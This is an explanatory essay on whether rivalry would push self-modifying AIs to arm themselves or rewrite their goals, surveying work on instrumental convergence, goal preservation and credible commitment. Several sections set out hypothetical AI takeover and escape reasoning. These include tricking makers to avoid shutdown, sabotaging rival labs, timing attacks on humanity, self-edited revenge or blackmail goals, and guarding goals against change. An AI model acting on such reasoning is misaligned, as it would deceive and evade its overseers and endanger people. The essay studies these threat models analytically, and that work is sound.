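# Would competition make advanced AIs redesign themselves to be more aggressive?

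## The question and the ideas behind it

Suppose that two AIs of roughly equal strength, A and B, can each edit their own code, and that there is not enough computing power for both. A might buy B out, agree on shares, break into B's machines or cut off B's electricity. A can also rewrite itself before the contest starts, whereas human rivals can change themselves only slightly. Writers on AI disagree about what A would change. Some expect it to arm itself, or to make itself more willing to fight or more intent on gaining power. Others expect it to leave its goals alone, to distrust any improved version of itself, or to find that a deal with B serves it better.

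In this debate, self-modification means an agent changing its own software, hardware, dispositions or goals, or building a successor to take its place. Most of the arguments concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities or more. In these arguments, such a system "wants" a result if it picks the actions it predicts will bring that result about, whether or not it feels anything.

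### What an AI could change

A could change its capabilities, its dispositions or its final goals. Changes to its capabilities could include speeding up its algorithms, planning further ahead or acquiring weapons. Its dispositions include how quickly it turns to force, how long it holds out in a negotiation, and whether it retaliates when doing so would leave it worse off. Its final goals are the things it values for their own sake. If A's designers built it to discover drugs, it could rewrite itself to value B's defeat as well, or instead.

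Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, draw a similar distinction mathematically. They describe an agent by its policy, a rule that picks the next action from everything the agent has done and observed so far. In their first model, each action combines a move in the outside world with a choice of the policy that will make the next move. In their second, the agent instead chooses the goals its later version will act on, which changes its later behaviour. Dispositions belong to the policy, and so does much of what we would call capability. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification on this account, because an agent that gets better with practice under a fixed learning rule is still following one policy. An accident can count, as when a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer, changing how it will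 act from then on.

Aggression is readiness to take resources from other agents, or to harm them, by force or threat. It is different from the ability to do these things. If A doubles its planning speed, it may use the extra speed to find a timetable under which both AIs get their work done. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013) lists several ways a system might protect itself: hardening its hardware, storing its data redundantly, spreading itself over many locations, and guarding against intrusion. Each of these makes A harder to beat without taking anything from B. A could also lower its threshold for attacking without gaining any new ability, and might end up weaker, because fights use up the computing power A was trying to gain.

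Weapons are a difficult case because they are a capability that an agent may hold purely to deter. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* uses the term "militarization drive" for an AI's instrumental reason to acquire means of defeating rivals. The term covers both weapons and a strategic posture aimed at victory, but an argument that an AI would acquire weapons does not by itself show that it would adopt that posture.

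### Goals, and what follows from having them

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps with a final one. A chess player who captures the opponent's queen is pursuing an instrumental goal; the final goal is checkmate. Economists describe final goals with a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent values them. A rational agent in their sense takes the action with the highest expected utility. It multiplies the score of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

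EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where a is an action, o ranges over the outcomes, P is the agent's estimate of probability and U its utility function.

One reason to expect an AI to fit this formula is competition. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) described someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. This person would drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up better off. Rivals who notice such an inconsistency can offer a series of trades that the victim welcomes individually but that together drain its resources. Omohundro argued that an AI able to inspect its own design would try to remove such weaknesses before anyone exploited them, and would end up as an agent that maximizes expected utility. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is more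 cautious. An agent that does not expect to meet such a swindler, or that refuses to bet, loses little by staying somewhat inconsistent, and it avoids the effort of fixing the inconsistency. Competition therefore gives an AI a reason to become more consistent, but the strength of that reason depends on which other agents it expects to meet.

The standard example of an agent with a simple utility function is the paperclip maximizer. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. Its makers meant well but specified its goals badly, and it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It does this without hating anyone, because people and their cities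 are made of material it could use for paperclips and nothing in its utility function counts against using them.

The example draws on two theses that Bostrom gave their usual wording in 2012. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent could, in principle, have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. One of Bostrom's illustrations is an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, which leaves open whether such an agent would be wise or rational in a fuller sense. He also allows small exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which goals real AIs are likely to have.

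The instrumental convergence thesis still allows some prediction. It holds that certain instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better cognition, better technology and more resources. For example, an AI that counts grains of sand and one that makes paperclips would both have a use for computing power, and neither could continue its work if someone switched it off.

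Aggression is not one of the five. Bostrom does conclude that an agent of this sort would in many situations have reason to eliminate threats to itself, if it could. But that conclusion is about what an agent would do when force is available and takes few resources. It does not follow that the agent would redesign itself to be readier to use force. The paperclip maximizer, for example, has no scruples to remove, because its utility function already permits any amount of violence that yields more paperclips. An agent like this would have reason to make itself more aggressive only if doing so gave it an advantage it could not get just by fighting whenever that serves its goals.

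### Improving oneself without losing one's goals

The classic argument that AIs would modify themselves at all comes from Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in the proceedings of a 2008 conference on AGI. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including a drive to improve themselves. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge like those people feel. He pointed out that most adults file tax returns for good instrumental reasons, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

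Most actions affect the world once, but a single improvement to an agent's own algorithms benefits everything the agent does afterwards, so it is worth more the earlier it comes. Mistakes can last just as long. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro said that a change that subtly altered the system's goals would make it behave badly, by its present standards, for its entire future. He therefore expected such systems to deliberate at length before changing their own code, to build detailed models of how they work, and to write their goals out explicitly so that later versions could not misinterpret them. He still expected them to modify themselves. If designers locked an AI out of its own code, or gave it a revulsion against editing itself, it could build a separate agent to do the forbidden computation.

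Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes the assumption that capable, goal-seeking systems will naturally try to improve themselves. Bostrom also treats better cognition as something that is useful but requires sacrifices. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own. His example of giving up cognition is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself to it for life and then digests part of its brain.

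Omohundro's caution rests on what is now called goal preservation, the instrumental reason an agent has to keep its present final goals from being changed. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains it with an AI that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. The AI can judge the switch only by its current goal, so it chooses the option it expects to produce more paperclips. If it expects a thousand paperclips from keeping its goal, and ten paperclips and a million thumbtacks from switching, it keeps its goal because the thumbtacks count for nothing. More generally, an agent with utility function U decides whether to adopt V by comparing the expected value of U, not V, under each choice.

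The argument applies only to final goals. An agent revises its instrumental goals as it learns, so a paperclip maximizer can adopt or drop a plan to seize B's computers without changing its final goal. The argument applies equally to good and bad final goals. Bostrom drew the hopeful conclusion in 2003 that an AI that starts out friendly has reason to stay friendly, just as a true friend would not try to become someone who wished you harm.

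It depends on an assumption about the agent's design, though. Everitt and colleagues describe an AI that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it overwrite its utility function with one that always returns the top score. An agent that judged each possible future by the goals it would have by then would make the change and no longer care about chess. They find that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent foresees the effects of its modifications and scores them by its current goals. Even for such an agent, Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions, the most important being when other agents can see its goals and respond to them.

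### Why the number of rivals matters

That exception depends on which other agents the AI faces. Miller and colleagues distinguish three situations. An AI may be so much more powerful than every other agent in its environment that it need not care how they treat it. It may face a few agents strong enough that their behaviour towards it matters. Or it may live in what they call a hyper-competitive environment, where an AI slightly less competitive than its peers dies.

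An AI far ahead of everyone might still be very dangerous to people, but it gains nothing by making other agents fear it, because it can already take what it wants. When A has B as a rival, A's design can affect what B does. Suppose A threatens to wreck the shared data centre if B takes more than half of it. Once B has done so, carrying out the threat would only leave A without its own share, and B can work this out in advance. A needs a commitment, a step that binds it to a later action it would otherwise not want to take, and it could make one by rewriting itself. It also needs observability, the extent to which other agents can see what its goals or code really are, because a commitment that B cannot detect will not change what B does. The paperclip maximizer could not gain this further advantage from redesigning itself when it had no rivals. But the same method would make a promise believable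 as easily as a threat, so the presence of rivals shows only that A has a reason to care how it is built, not whether it would become more aggressive.

Much of the older literature assumed that the first superintelligence would improve too quickly for anyone to catch it. Turchin and Denkenberger think the likelihood of similarly strong rivals depends on how fast AIs improve and how many teams are close behind. They calculate that if a thousand teams reached AGI at random moments within one year, the second AI would typically arrive about eight hours after the first. They concede that most AI teams are not trying to build AGI, so the figure is best read as an illustration of how having more competitors shortens the leader's head start. The outcome also depends on whether the gap then widens or narrows, and they cite arguments for both.

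Much of the case for unlimited resource acquisition in Bostrom's 2012 paper concerns a "singleton", an agent with no significant rivals. Bostrom wrote that if an AI is unsure whether it has powerful rivals, strategic considerations complicate the convergent reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". The list of five instrumental goals therefore cannot simply be applied to A and B.

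### The argument in premises

The claim that competition would make advanced AIs redesign themselves to be more aggressive needs all of the following.

1. The AI has final goals that last, and it chooses actions, including changes to itself, for their effect on those goals. See "Whether AIs are the kind of agents the argument assumes".
2. It expects to compete with rivals strong enough to affect whether it reaches its goals. See "The case that rivalry would make an AI arm itself".
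3. It can change itself, or build a successor, and can predict the result well enough to take the risk. See "The case that an AI would keep its goals and fear its own improvement".
4. Some such change would serve the goals it has now better than staying as it is. See "Why an AI might rewrite its own goals to influence rivals".
5. Of the changes open to it, the one that serves those goals best is an aggressive one. See "The case that rivals would do better by bargaining" and "Whether choosing one's own preferences favours aggression".

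Someone could accept the first four and still reject the conclusion, because self-modification could make A a faster planner, a better-defended system or a more trustworthy trading partner without making it more aggressive. How hard the fourth is to satisfy depends on what A proposes to change. A faster algorithm that leaves A's goals unchanged would serve almost any goal, but A would adopt a new final goal only if it had reasons strong enough to overcome the argument for preserving its current ones. Dispositions fall somewhere in between, and much of the disagreement is about them. For example, a readiness to retaliate may be worth having if B sees it and backs down, but ruinous if B has given itself the same disposition.

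## The case that rivalry would make an AI arm itself

An AI whose goal has no natural limit, such as creating as many happy people or paperclips as possible, can always use more of the Earth's matter, so it would compete with any other agent that wants that matter. In 2018 Turchin and Denkenberger argued that such an AI would try to gain power over its actual and possible rivals, whatever its final goal, and would therefore build the means to defeat them. They extended this to any AI that needs to exist for a long time. The argument doesn't cover an AI with a small, local task, but they thought such an AI would have little effect on world events.

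### Five kinds of enemy

An AI's earliest possible enemies are its makers, because they can switch it off. To escape them, it may need to trick them or find holes in their software. States could also become enemies. If an AI disabled a country's nuclear weapons, that country would regard this as an act of war even if nobody was hurt. Other research teams matter because any of them might produce a rival, and even the AI's own makers might start a second copy with different goals. Against a team, the AI could use fairly simple methods, such as wiping hard drives, planting errors in code or harassing researchers with late-night phone calls. Turchin and Denkenberger think stopping these teams may be more urgent than disarming governments, because rival AIs could be much harder to fight once they exist. Even an AI with no current rivals may prepare for one that somebody builds later, or for one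 it might meet in space.

This reasoning applies to benevolent AIs too. To protect everyone from dangerous AIs, a benevolent AI has to be able to reach everyone, which takes about as much power as conquest does. It would prefer not to harm people, but if its success were in doubt, it could calculate that accepting some deaths for the sake of a very good outcome has the highest expected utility. A young AI that is short of time might also choose a crude and violent plan because a gentler one takes more computation to find. Even two benevolent AIs could arm themselves against each other if each suspected the other of lying about its goals, since any code they showed each other could be fake. Each might then build weapons to improve its bargaining position, even if neither planned a war.

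*Toy model*, a blog post about imaginary agents that push boxes around a grid, gives a small example of the same pattern. Two weak overseers carry remote controls that can switch the agents off or change their goals. Three of the four agents would want to kill both overseers and take the remotes. The fourth, whose only goal is to keep the overseers safe, would want to kill one of them and use the captured remote against the other agents to protect the survivor. The post concludes that richer and more competitive environments push agents with different goals towards the same behaviour, even when that behaviour temporarily goes against what they want. It covers only what each agent would like to do, not how the four would negotiate.

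How alarming this is depends on what counts as arming. Turchin and Denkenberger follow the military theorist Clausewitz in defining war by its effect on an opponent's will or existence, regardless of the equipment used or the number of casualties. Hacking and disinformation therefore count as weapons. This broad definition makes it more plausible that nearly every ambitious AI would arm itself, but it also means that an AI could count as armed just by becoming very good at breaking into computers. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a milder idea of power, in which resources, information and better cognition all increase an agent's ability to achieve its goals. Much of what A would gain by preparing for B is power in this sense, and A could use it for many purposes besides fighting.

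### When taking pays better than trading

The mathematical support for this argument comes from Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They model a universe of n regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. The resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there, and its action changes the region's state and may use up resources or produce new ones. Technology counts as a resource, so a rocket might open up actions in regions that the agent could not otherwise reach. When the agent stops, it adds up how much it values the final state of each region:

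U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Of all the strategies its resources allow, it follows one that gives the highest total.

Suppose the agent does not care what happens in region h, where B keeps its data centre. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about what they call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in h that never uses up the resources the agent puts in and at some point produces new ones.

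- If a cheap lunch is available in h and does not interfere with some best strategy for the other regions, then at least one best strategy extracts resources from h.
- Let u be the best result the agent can get in the other regions without anything from h. If the resources from h would let it do better than u, then every best strategy extracts resources from h.
- Suppose the agent does care about h, but the difference between the best and worst states of h is worth at most Δ to it. Every best strategy still extracts resources from h if they raise the result elsewhere above u + Δ.

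In the last proof, an agent that takes nothing from h gets at most u elsewhere, plus the value of h in its best state. An agent that exploits h gets more than u + Δ elsewhere, plus at least the value of h in its worst state. Those two values of h differ by at most Δ, so exploiting h always gives the agent more in total.

They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent wants bits set to 1 but doesn't care about the bits in region h. It can burn any ordered bit, whether a 0 or a 1, to gain one unit of energy, permanently disordering that bit. It can also use one unit to flip a bit. Suppose h has three bits, the only other region has three bits set to 0, and the agent starts with no energy. If it burns everything in h, it can turn all three zeros into ones. If it leaves h alone, it must burn one of its own zeros to flip another, and it finishes with a single 1. An agent that valued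 ones in h would also change the region, setting or burning nearly every 0 there.

In the model, trade is one more way to get resources. The agent will trade with whoever lives in region h only as long as trade brings it more than it could get by force or other means. Turchin and Denkenberger quote this conclusion in support of their own. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trade could well be the easiest course for a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. They are warning about an agent strong enough that no one could stop it from rearranging a region.

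A and B, however, are about equally strong, and the model represents that situation badly. Only the agent makes choices in it. Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, so B could not answer an attack on h by striking A somewhere else. A's reserves are safe by definition, and a fight that permanently uses up weapons is not a "cheap lunch", so the theorems do not cover it. The model can include other agents only if A can already predict what they will do. It therefore gives good reason to expect A to take things when taking them uses few resources, but it does not settle whether A should fight an equal. A's utility function also stays the same throughout.

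*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects more generally that an agent will not necessarily pursue something that would improve its chances of reaching its goals. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's formal model does, because it always finds and follows a best strategy. Real systems search imperfectly, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their model does not predict when a limited system would start to behave this way.

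### How large is the leader's head start?

Turchin and Denkenberger expect the strength of an AI's drive to arm to depend partly on takeoff, the period in which an AI improves from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff is fast, one AI pulls ahead and can defeat the others with small, precise interventions. A slow takeoff produces many AIs of similar ability, each of which has to invest more in heavily destructive weapons. They expect these AIs to form two blocs, much as voters in some countries settle into two parties, and then to enter a cold war that deterrence makes fairly stable but that could still turn into open war. Rivalry might also lead the most advanced AI to make riskier changes to its own code to stay ahead, and a team that learned of a rival's takeoff might launch its own AI before it was ready.

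The eight-hour gap in their example of a thousand teams seems to be an average, although they call it a median. A thousand random moments divide a year's 8,760 hours into 1,001 intervals, which average 8.75 hours. The median is nearer six hours, because a minority of long gaps pulls the average up. The result is also sensitive to the assumptions. With ten serious teams instead of a thousand, the average gap is about 33 days. If a thousand finishing times instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two months, nearly all still fall within a year. But the earliest teams are then in the curve's thin tail, so the leader's average head start is about two and a half weeks.

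Whether hours or weeks are enough depends on how long it takes to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The polarity problem*, model a leading AI that plans an attack and a later one that prepares a defence. The attack succeeds if

attack time < lag time + defence time

where the lag is the leader's head start. With a lag of eight hours, an attack that takes a week to prepare works only if the defence takes longer than six days and sixteen hours. If they take the average lag to be 15 days, the average attack to take 30 days and the average defence 3, with modest uncertainty about each, the chance that one AI ends up alone is about 0.3 percent. With a lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, it is almost certain.

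The length of takeoff cancels out of the inequality because both AIs go through it, which seems to contradict Turchin and Denkenberger. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that takeoff lasts equally long for every AI, and that relative strength makes no difference once an attack and a defence are ready. If a longer takeoff lets a second team copy the leader's methods and catch up, its length does matter.

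They also find that having more rivals can make an AI more defensive. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has less reason to expect its attack to succeed and more reason to fear that another attack is already on the way. Each additional rival is another opponent to beat and another possible attacker. In their two-agent version, the leader usually attacks unless failure is heavily penalised. With many agents who are unsure of their rank, defence becomes more advantageous, and A might spend its effort on fixing vulnerabilities in its own systems.

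### Striking before stronger rivals appear

An AI that cannot defend itself and expects to fall behind has a reason to attack early, and a simple calculation shows how strong that reason could be. Imagine an AI that would have a 1 percent chance of defeating humanity if it attacked on its first day. The chance grows by a constant factor each year until it reaches 100 percent. Meanwhile new AIs keep appearing. Each wants the whole world for a different purpose, so they must eventually fight one another, and each has an equal chance of winning that war. The AI's overall chance of getting what it wants is then

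W(t) = P(t) / N(t)

where P is its chance of defeating humanity at time t and N is the number of AIs, itself included.

If P doubles every year while N grows by half, the AI should wait. P reaches 100 percent after a little more than six and a half years, when W is about 7 percent. The AI should then attack at once, since waiting longer would only add competitors. If instead P grows by half every year while N doubles, W starts at 1 percent and falls by a quarter each year, so the AI's best chance is on the first day, even if that chance is only one in a hundred thousand. On these assumptions, the AIs that improve most slowly have the most reason to make hopeless attacks. They might also sabotage other projects to gain time. Each AI would also have to count the next version of itself as a rival if its makers planned to adjust its goals.

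Two such AIs might be unable to keep a truce until they had beaten humanity together. Suppose that each has a 50 percent chance of final victory if both wait. If only one strikes the other, its chance is 51 percent and its victim's is 10 percent. If both strike, each has a 20 percent chance. Each AI does better by striking, whatever the other does, so both strike and end up with 20 percent instead of 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leads to a result that is worse for both. But the dilemma depends on the one-point gain from striking an AI that is waiting. If that strike gave a 49 percent chance instead of 51, neither AI would gain by breaking a truce that the other was keeping.

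Other assumptions also make these AIs more likely to turn violent: a failed attack is no worse than waiting to lose, the AIs cannot divide the world between them, and they cannot choose to defend themselves. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, by contrast, an AI that is behind would usually defend itself, because the leader would probably destroy it before it finished preparing an attack.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has a similar dilemma but ends differently. Two AIs whose goals conflict with humanity's have gained influence over weapons in several countries. They estimate that they have a 10 percent chance of taking over, and they expect an American AI with far more computing power to overtake them soon. They try to provoke a wider war, and when that fails they use their weapons as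 leverage for a deal that gives them three quarters of space. As fiction, the scenario cannot show which ending is more likely, but it illustrates how an AI could also use weapons it acquired for conquest to negotiate. One of the two AIs takes great care to prevent anyone from changing its goals.

### From weapons to changed values

An AI could do everything described so far without changing its original goals. Turchin and Denkenberger also argue, in two steps, that arming itself would change what an AI is like.

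One argument starts with an AI that is not a maximizer, perhaps because it has several values that it never combines into a single score. In a contest for world domination, the argument goes, this AI must either lose or behave for a time like a maximizer with military goals. War makes this easy because success is simple to measure. One side wins, and until then the resources each side controls are a rough guide to who is ahead. The AI would be like civilians who set aside their differences and put on uniform in wartime. Civilians usually expect to take the uniform off again, and this step likewise changes the AI's behaviour temporarily and leaves its final goals in place.

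The other step is that military power, which the AI built up as a means, replaces its original goal. An AI that has built and tested weapons can use them to solve problems with little extra effort. If it has become better at violence than at negotiation, it will tend to choose violence, even where talking would have worked. Its military parts may also start acting to preserve themselves, much as arms manufacturers lobby for military spending. The AI might then never return to its original goal. Turchin and Denkenberger cite the Soviet Union, which set out to improve workers' lives and spent an enormous share of its resources on its military.

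They mix this with a different reason why an AI might never disarm, which is that there could always be another enemy, such as an alien civilization at an unknown distance or a colony of the AI's own copies that had changed along the way. An AI with unbounded goals might therefore keep putting off the good it meant to do until it had secured more of the universe, even though its final goals had not changed. People living under such an AI might not notice the difference between it and one that had come to value military strength for its own sake, but only the first would disarm if it became convinced that the threat had gone.

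There is some experimental evidence on whether today's AI systems let a means replace the goal it was meant to serve, although none of it involves weapons or rivals. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a simulated share portfolio. In one version the model's lasting goal was to cut emissions, but its instructions told it to pursue profit first, as a step towards that goal, and to switch back once the fund met a set target. All four models, which dated from 2024, drifted further from their original goal the longer they had pursued the temporary one.

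In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, using profit as the lasting goal and lower emissions as the temporary one. Most models recognized when to switch back to profit, but some did not fully make the switch. In a harder version, the newer models took over a portfolio and message history from an older model that had already drifted. After a long temporary phase, most of them invested new money correctly but failed to sell the shares left over from the temporary goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten rounds.

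These results make it plausible that a temporary goal can still affect an AI's behavior after it has served its purpose. Arike and colleagues found signs that their models were increasingly copying patterns from earlier in the session, which is very different from deliberately changing their values. Newer models did better when they started afresh. An AI able to redesign itself might control its goals much better, or it might introduce larger errors when it edited them.

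The historical examples are weaker evidence. Besides the Soviet Union, Turchin and Denkenberger mention the wars that Christian empires fought despite a religion of love. They chose cases in which an idealistic movement became warlike, so we can't infer from them how often that happens. Human institutions also change for reasons that may not apply to an AI. A ministry or an arms factory employs people whose careers depend on it, and new leaders with different goals can replace the founders. An AI's targeting software has no comparable stake in its own survival unless its design or training gives it one.

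Turchin and Denkenberger consider the objection that a superintelligent AI would foresee this distortion of its values and limit its military preparations to avoid it. They reply that this would work only if it were the sole AI. With several rivals, the arms race results from how they respond to one another, and no single AI can stop it by foreseeing where it leads. Manhattan Project scientists warned of the dangers of a nuclear arms race in 1945, but their warning did not prevent one.

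This is a good answer to the claim that foresight would prevent an arms race. If B is arming, A may have to arm as well, even if both would prefer that neither did. But it is less convincing about values. B's weapons give A a reason to build its own, but the added danger also gives A a reason to make sure it keeps using them for its original purposes. The scientists who gave the warning also did not control the arsenals, whereas A would both foresee the danger and decide how to change its own code. Rivalry would force A to accept distorted values only if protecting its goals slowed it down too much. A might skip checking its changes if each check took a week and B was eight hours behind, but if a check took a few minutes, A could arm itself and keep its values.

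## Why an AI might rewrite its own goals to influence rivals

A could prepare for B in all the ways described so far without changing its goals. Omohundro expected almost every advanced AI to keep its goals unchanged, but in his 2008 talk he allowed three exceptions. Two don't involve rivals and arise when a utility function refers to its own contents, or takes up so much storage that deleting part of it would save resources. He credited the third to the researcher Carl Shulman. In a conflict, an AI could add a desire for revenge to its utility function, so that it valued punishing anyone who harmed it, even when doing so left it worse off. If it then showed the new utility function to its opponent, the opponent would have a reason not to attack.

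This could make A's threat to wreck the shared data centre believable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the data centre has 100 units of computing power, and that B can take half, or seize 80 and leave A with 20. With its old goals, A would accept the 20 rather than wreck the data centre and leave both with nothing, so B seizes the 80. Now suppose A rewrites itself so that wrecking the data centre after a seizure is worth as much to it as 40 units. A would then do it, since 40 is more than 20. B prefers 50 to nothing, so it takes only half. A has reason to make this change even under its old goals, which give no weight to revenge, because it ends up with 50 units instead of 20.

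If the plan works, A never takes revenge. If B misses the change or thinks it is a bluff, B seizes the 80, A wrecks the data centre, and A is left with nothing. On these numbers, A should make the change only if it thinks B is more than 40 percent likely to believe it.

By giving itself a desire for revenge, A has become more willing to do harm, and so more aggressive, although here it uses that desire only to protect an equal share. A small change to this goal would let A demand more than that. If A valued wrecking the data centre whenever B kept more than 20, B would do best to hand over the other 80.

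Bostrom gave a broader list of exceptions in 2012, and two of them involve other agents. One is "social signaling". An agent may miss out on good deals because partners can't trust it to do its part, so it might make keeping its earlier commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. Agents that could change their goals flexibly and openly could use this ability to enforce deals among themselves. The other is "social preferences". Other agents may care what an agent's goals are, which gives it a reason to change them to please or frustrate those agents.

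Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives an example of the second kind. A stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximizer, reads its code and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the paperclip maximizer refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the paperclip maximizer obeys. The captor uses a threat, but the AI that rewrites its goals becomes less dangerous.

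### Why the AI does not simply act differently

In their 2020 paper, Miller and colleagues develop these exceptions into a general argument. They give three conditions that should cover most cases in which an AI would want to change its utility function:

1. The AI expects to do better, as measured by its old utility function, if it makes the change.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

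They think the first condition is probably both necessary and sufficient, but that it will usually hold only when the other two do. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent anywhere would not meet the second condition and would probably not rewrite its goals.

A referee pointed out in the peer reviews published with the paper that the first condition looks contradictory. If a new behaviour would serve the AI's present goals better, the AI could adopt that behaviour and keep its goals. Miller and colleagues replied, in a passage added before publication, that sometimes the best available behaviour includes changing one's goals. For example, a villain with a gun and a brain scanner might threaten to destroy everything you value unless the scanner shows that you now value something else. The referee accepted this case but doubted that it supported a general claim.

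In the data centre example, A cannot get the same result by resolving to take revenge while keeping its old goals. With those goals, A would accept 20 units after a seizure rather than get none, and B would know this from reading A's code. Changing its goals helps A because it removes a later choice that A would get wrong under the old ones.

This reply assumes that the AI judges each choice only by what it will bring about from then on. Another referee objected that an AI using updateless decision theory would not need to change its goals. Such an AI follows the policy that would have been best to adopt before it knew what situation it would face, even when a particular step hurts it. It could wreck the data centre without valuing revenge, if a policy of doing so keeps B from seizing more than half. The referee thought that AIs would rather switch to this decision theory than change what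 they value. Häggström concedes something similar about his captured paperclip maximizer. It obeys under either of the two classical theories of rational choice, but seems not to under functional decision theory, a newer and controversial approach designed partly to make agents immune to such blackmail.

Miller and colleagues left decision theory aside, so the objection still applies to their claim about goals. It matters less to the question of aggression, because B faces the same retaliation whether A enjoys revenge or merely follows a policy of taking it. The difference would appear later, because a taste for revenge could lead A to attack when attacking served no other purpose, and an updateless A has no such taste.

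### Promises, threats and demands

Most of the paper consists of small games in which an AI benefits from changing its utility function in public. In one, a person called Alice can play Nice or Mean, and the AI does better if she plays Nice. It promises her a reward for playing Nice, but once she has done so, it has nothing to gain by giving it to her. Alice foresees this and plays Mean. A threat to punish her for playing Mean would not be credible either, just as A's threat to wreck the data centre was not credible before A rewrote itself. The AI could solve both problems by giving itself a strong dislike of breaking its word.

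In an example with invented numbers, Nice is worth 10 to the AI, Mean is worth 0, and carrying out either a reward or a punishment lowers its utility by 3. Its new utility function subtracts another 5 if it breaks its word.

- If it has promised a reward and Alice has played Nice, paying leaves it with 7 and cheating with 5, so it pays. Alice expects this and plays Nice. By its old goals, the AI has gained 7.
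- If it has threatened punishment and Alice has played Mean, punishing her leaves it at −3 and backing down at −5, so it would punish her. Alice expects this and plays Nice. By its old goals, the AI has gained 10.

A threat that works is better for the AI than a promise that works, because the AI never has to carry out the threat. If Alice doubts the AI, though, it loses 3 by making a threat and nothing by making a promise. With these numbers, the threat is better on average only if Alice is more likely than not to believe it. An AI that can prove its intentions would therefore have some reason to prefer threats, at least towards someone who cannot threaten it in return. But the AI changed itself to be more honest, which also makes its promises to its allies believable.

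An AI that expects to deal with the same partners many times might not need to rewrite itself, because it would lose future business by cheating. Miller and colleagues accept that reputation could make such changes less valuable, but they give two reasons why it might not be a substitute for them. The gain from a single betrayal may outweigh the value of a good reputation. And an AI that can edit its utility function has less to lose from a bad reputation, since after cheating one partner it could make itself visibly honest and gain the trust of future ones. Others would know this and so give less weight to its record.

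AIs also face pressure to make the change simply because it is available. Miller and colleagues compare it to a spell that forces you to tell the truth, which you could cast on yourself before a first date, a criminal trial or a business negotiation. Once everyone knows the spell exists, people will distrust you if you don't cast it.

In one negotiation example, an agent can gain by making its goals tougher. Two agents must agree how to split $100, or both get nothing. If one has changed its utility function so that getting less than $80 is terrible for it, the other will probably accept $20, since the alternative is nothing. If both have made this change, neither will accept $20, so both get nothing.

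Judged by their old goals, both AIs would have done better to split the money equally, or even to give way. The danger is greatest when both change their goals at the same time. If B sees A's new utility function before changing its own, B's best choice is to accept $20, so each AI has a reason to change first. Miller and colleagues are very uncertain about how an AI would change its goals to gain an advantage, because there are many kinds of negotiation and nobody knows which kinds an AI would expect.

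### Blackmail and how to resist it

A blackmailer needs its victim to believe that harm will follow if the victim refuses to pay, and that no harm will follow if it pays. An AI could make both believable by publicly giving itself a utility function that makes it honest whenever it blackmails someone. A potential victim could likewise give itself a strong dislike of paying. If blackmailers believed that it would never pay, even when it thought the threat was real, they would probably leave it alone. But if the blackmailer and the victim had each made their change without noticing the other's, the blackmailer would threaten, the victim would refuse, and the blackmailer would carry out the threat and gain nothing.

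The defensive change is hard to specify because the AI must first define blackmail. Holding out for $80 when splitting $100 looks close to blackmail, while asking for $50 looks reasonable, and a barista who withholds a latte until the customer pays $3.95 is making an ordinary sale. An AI that refused every conditional demand could not trade. An AI might also want to keep the option of bribing some of its enemies to join it against the others.

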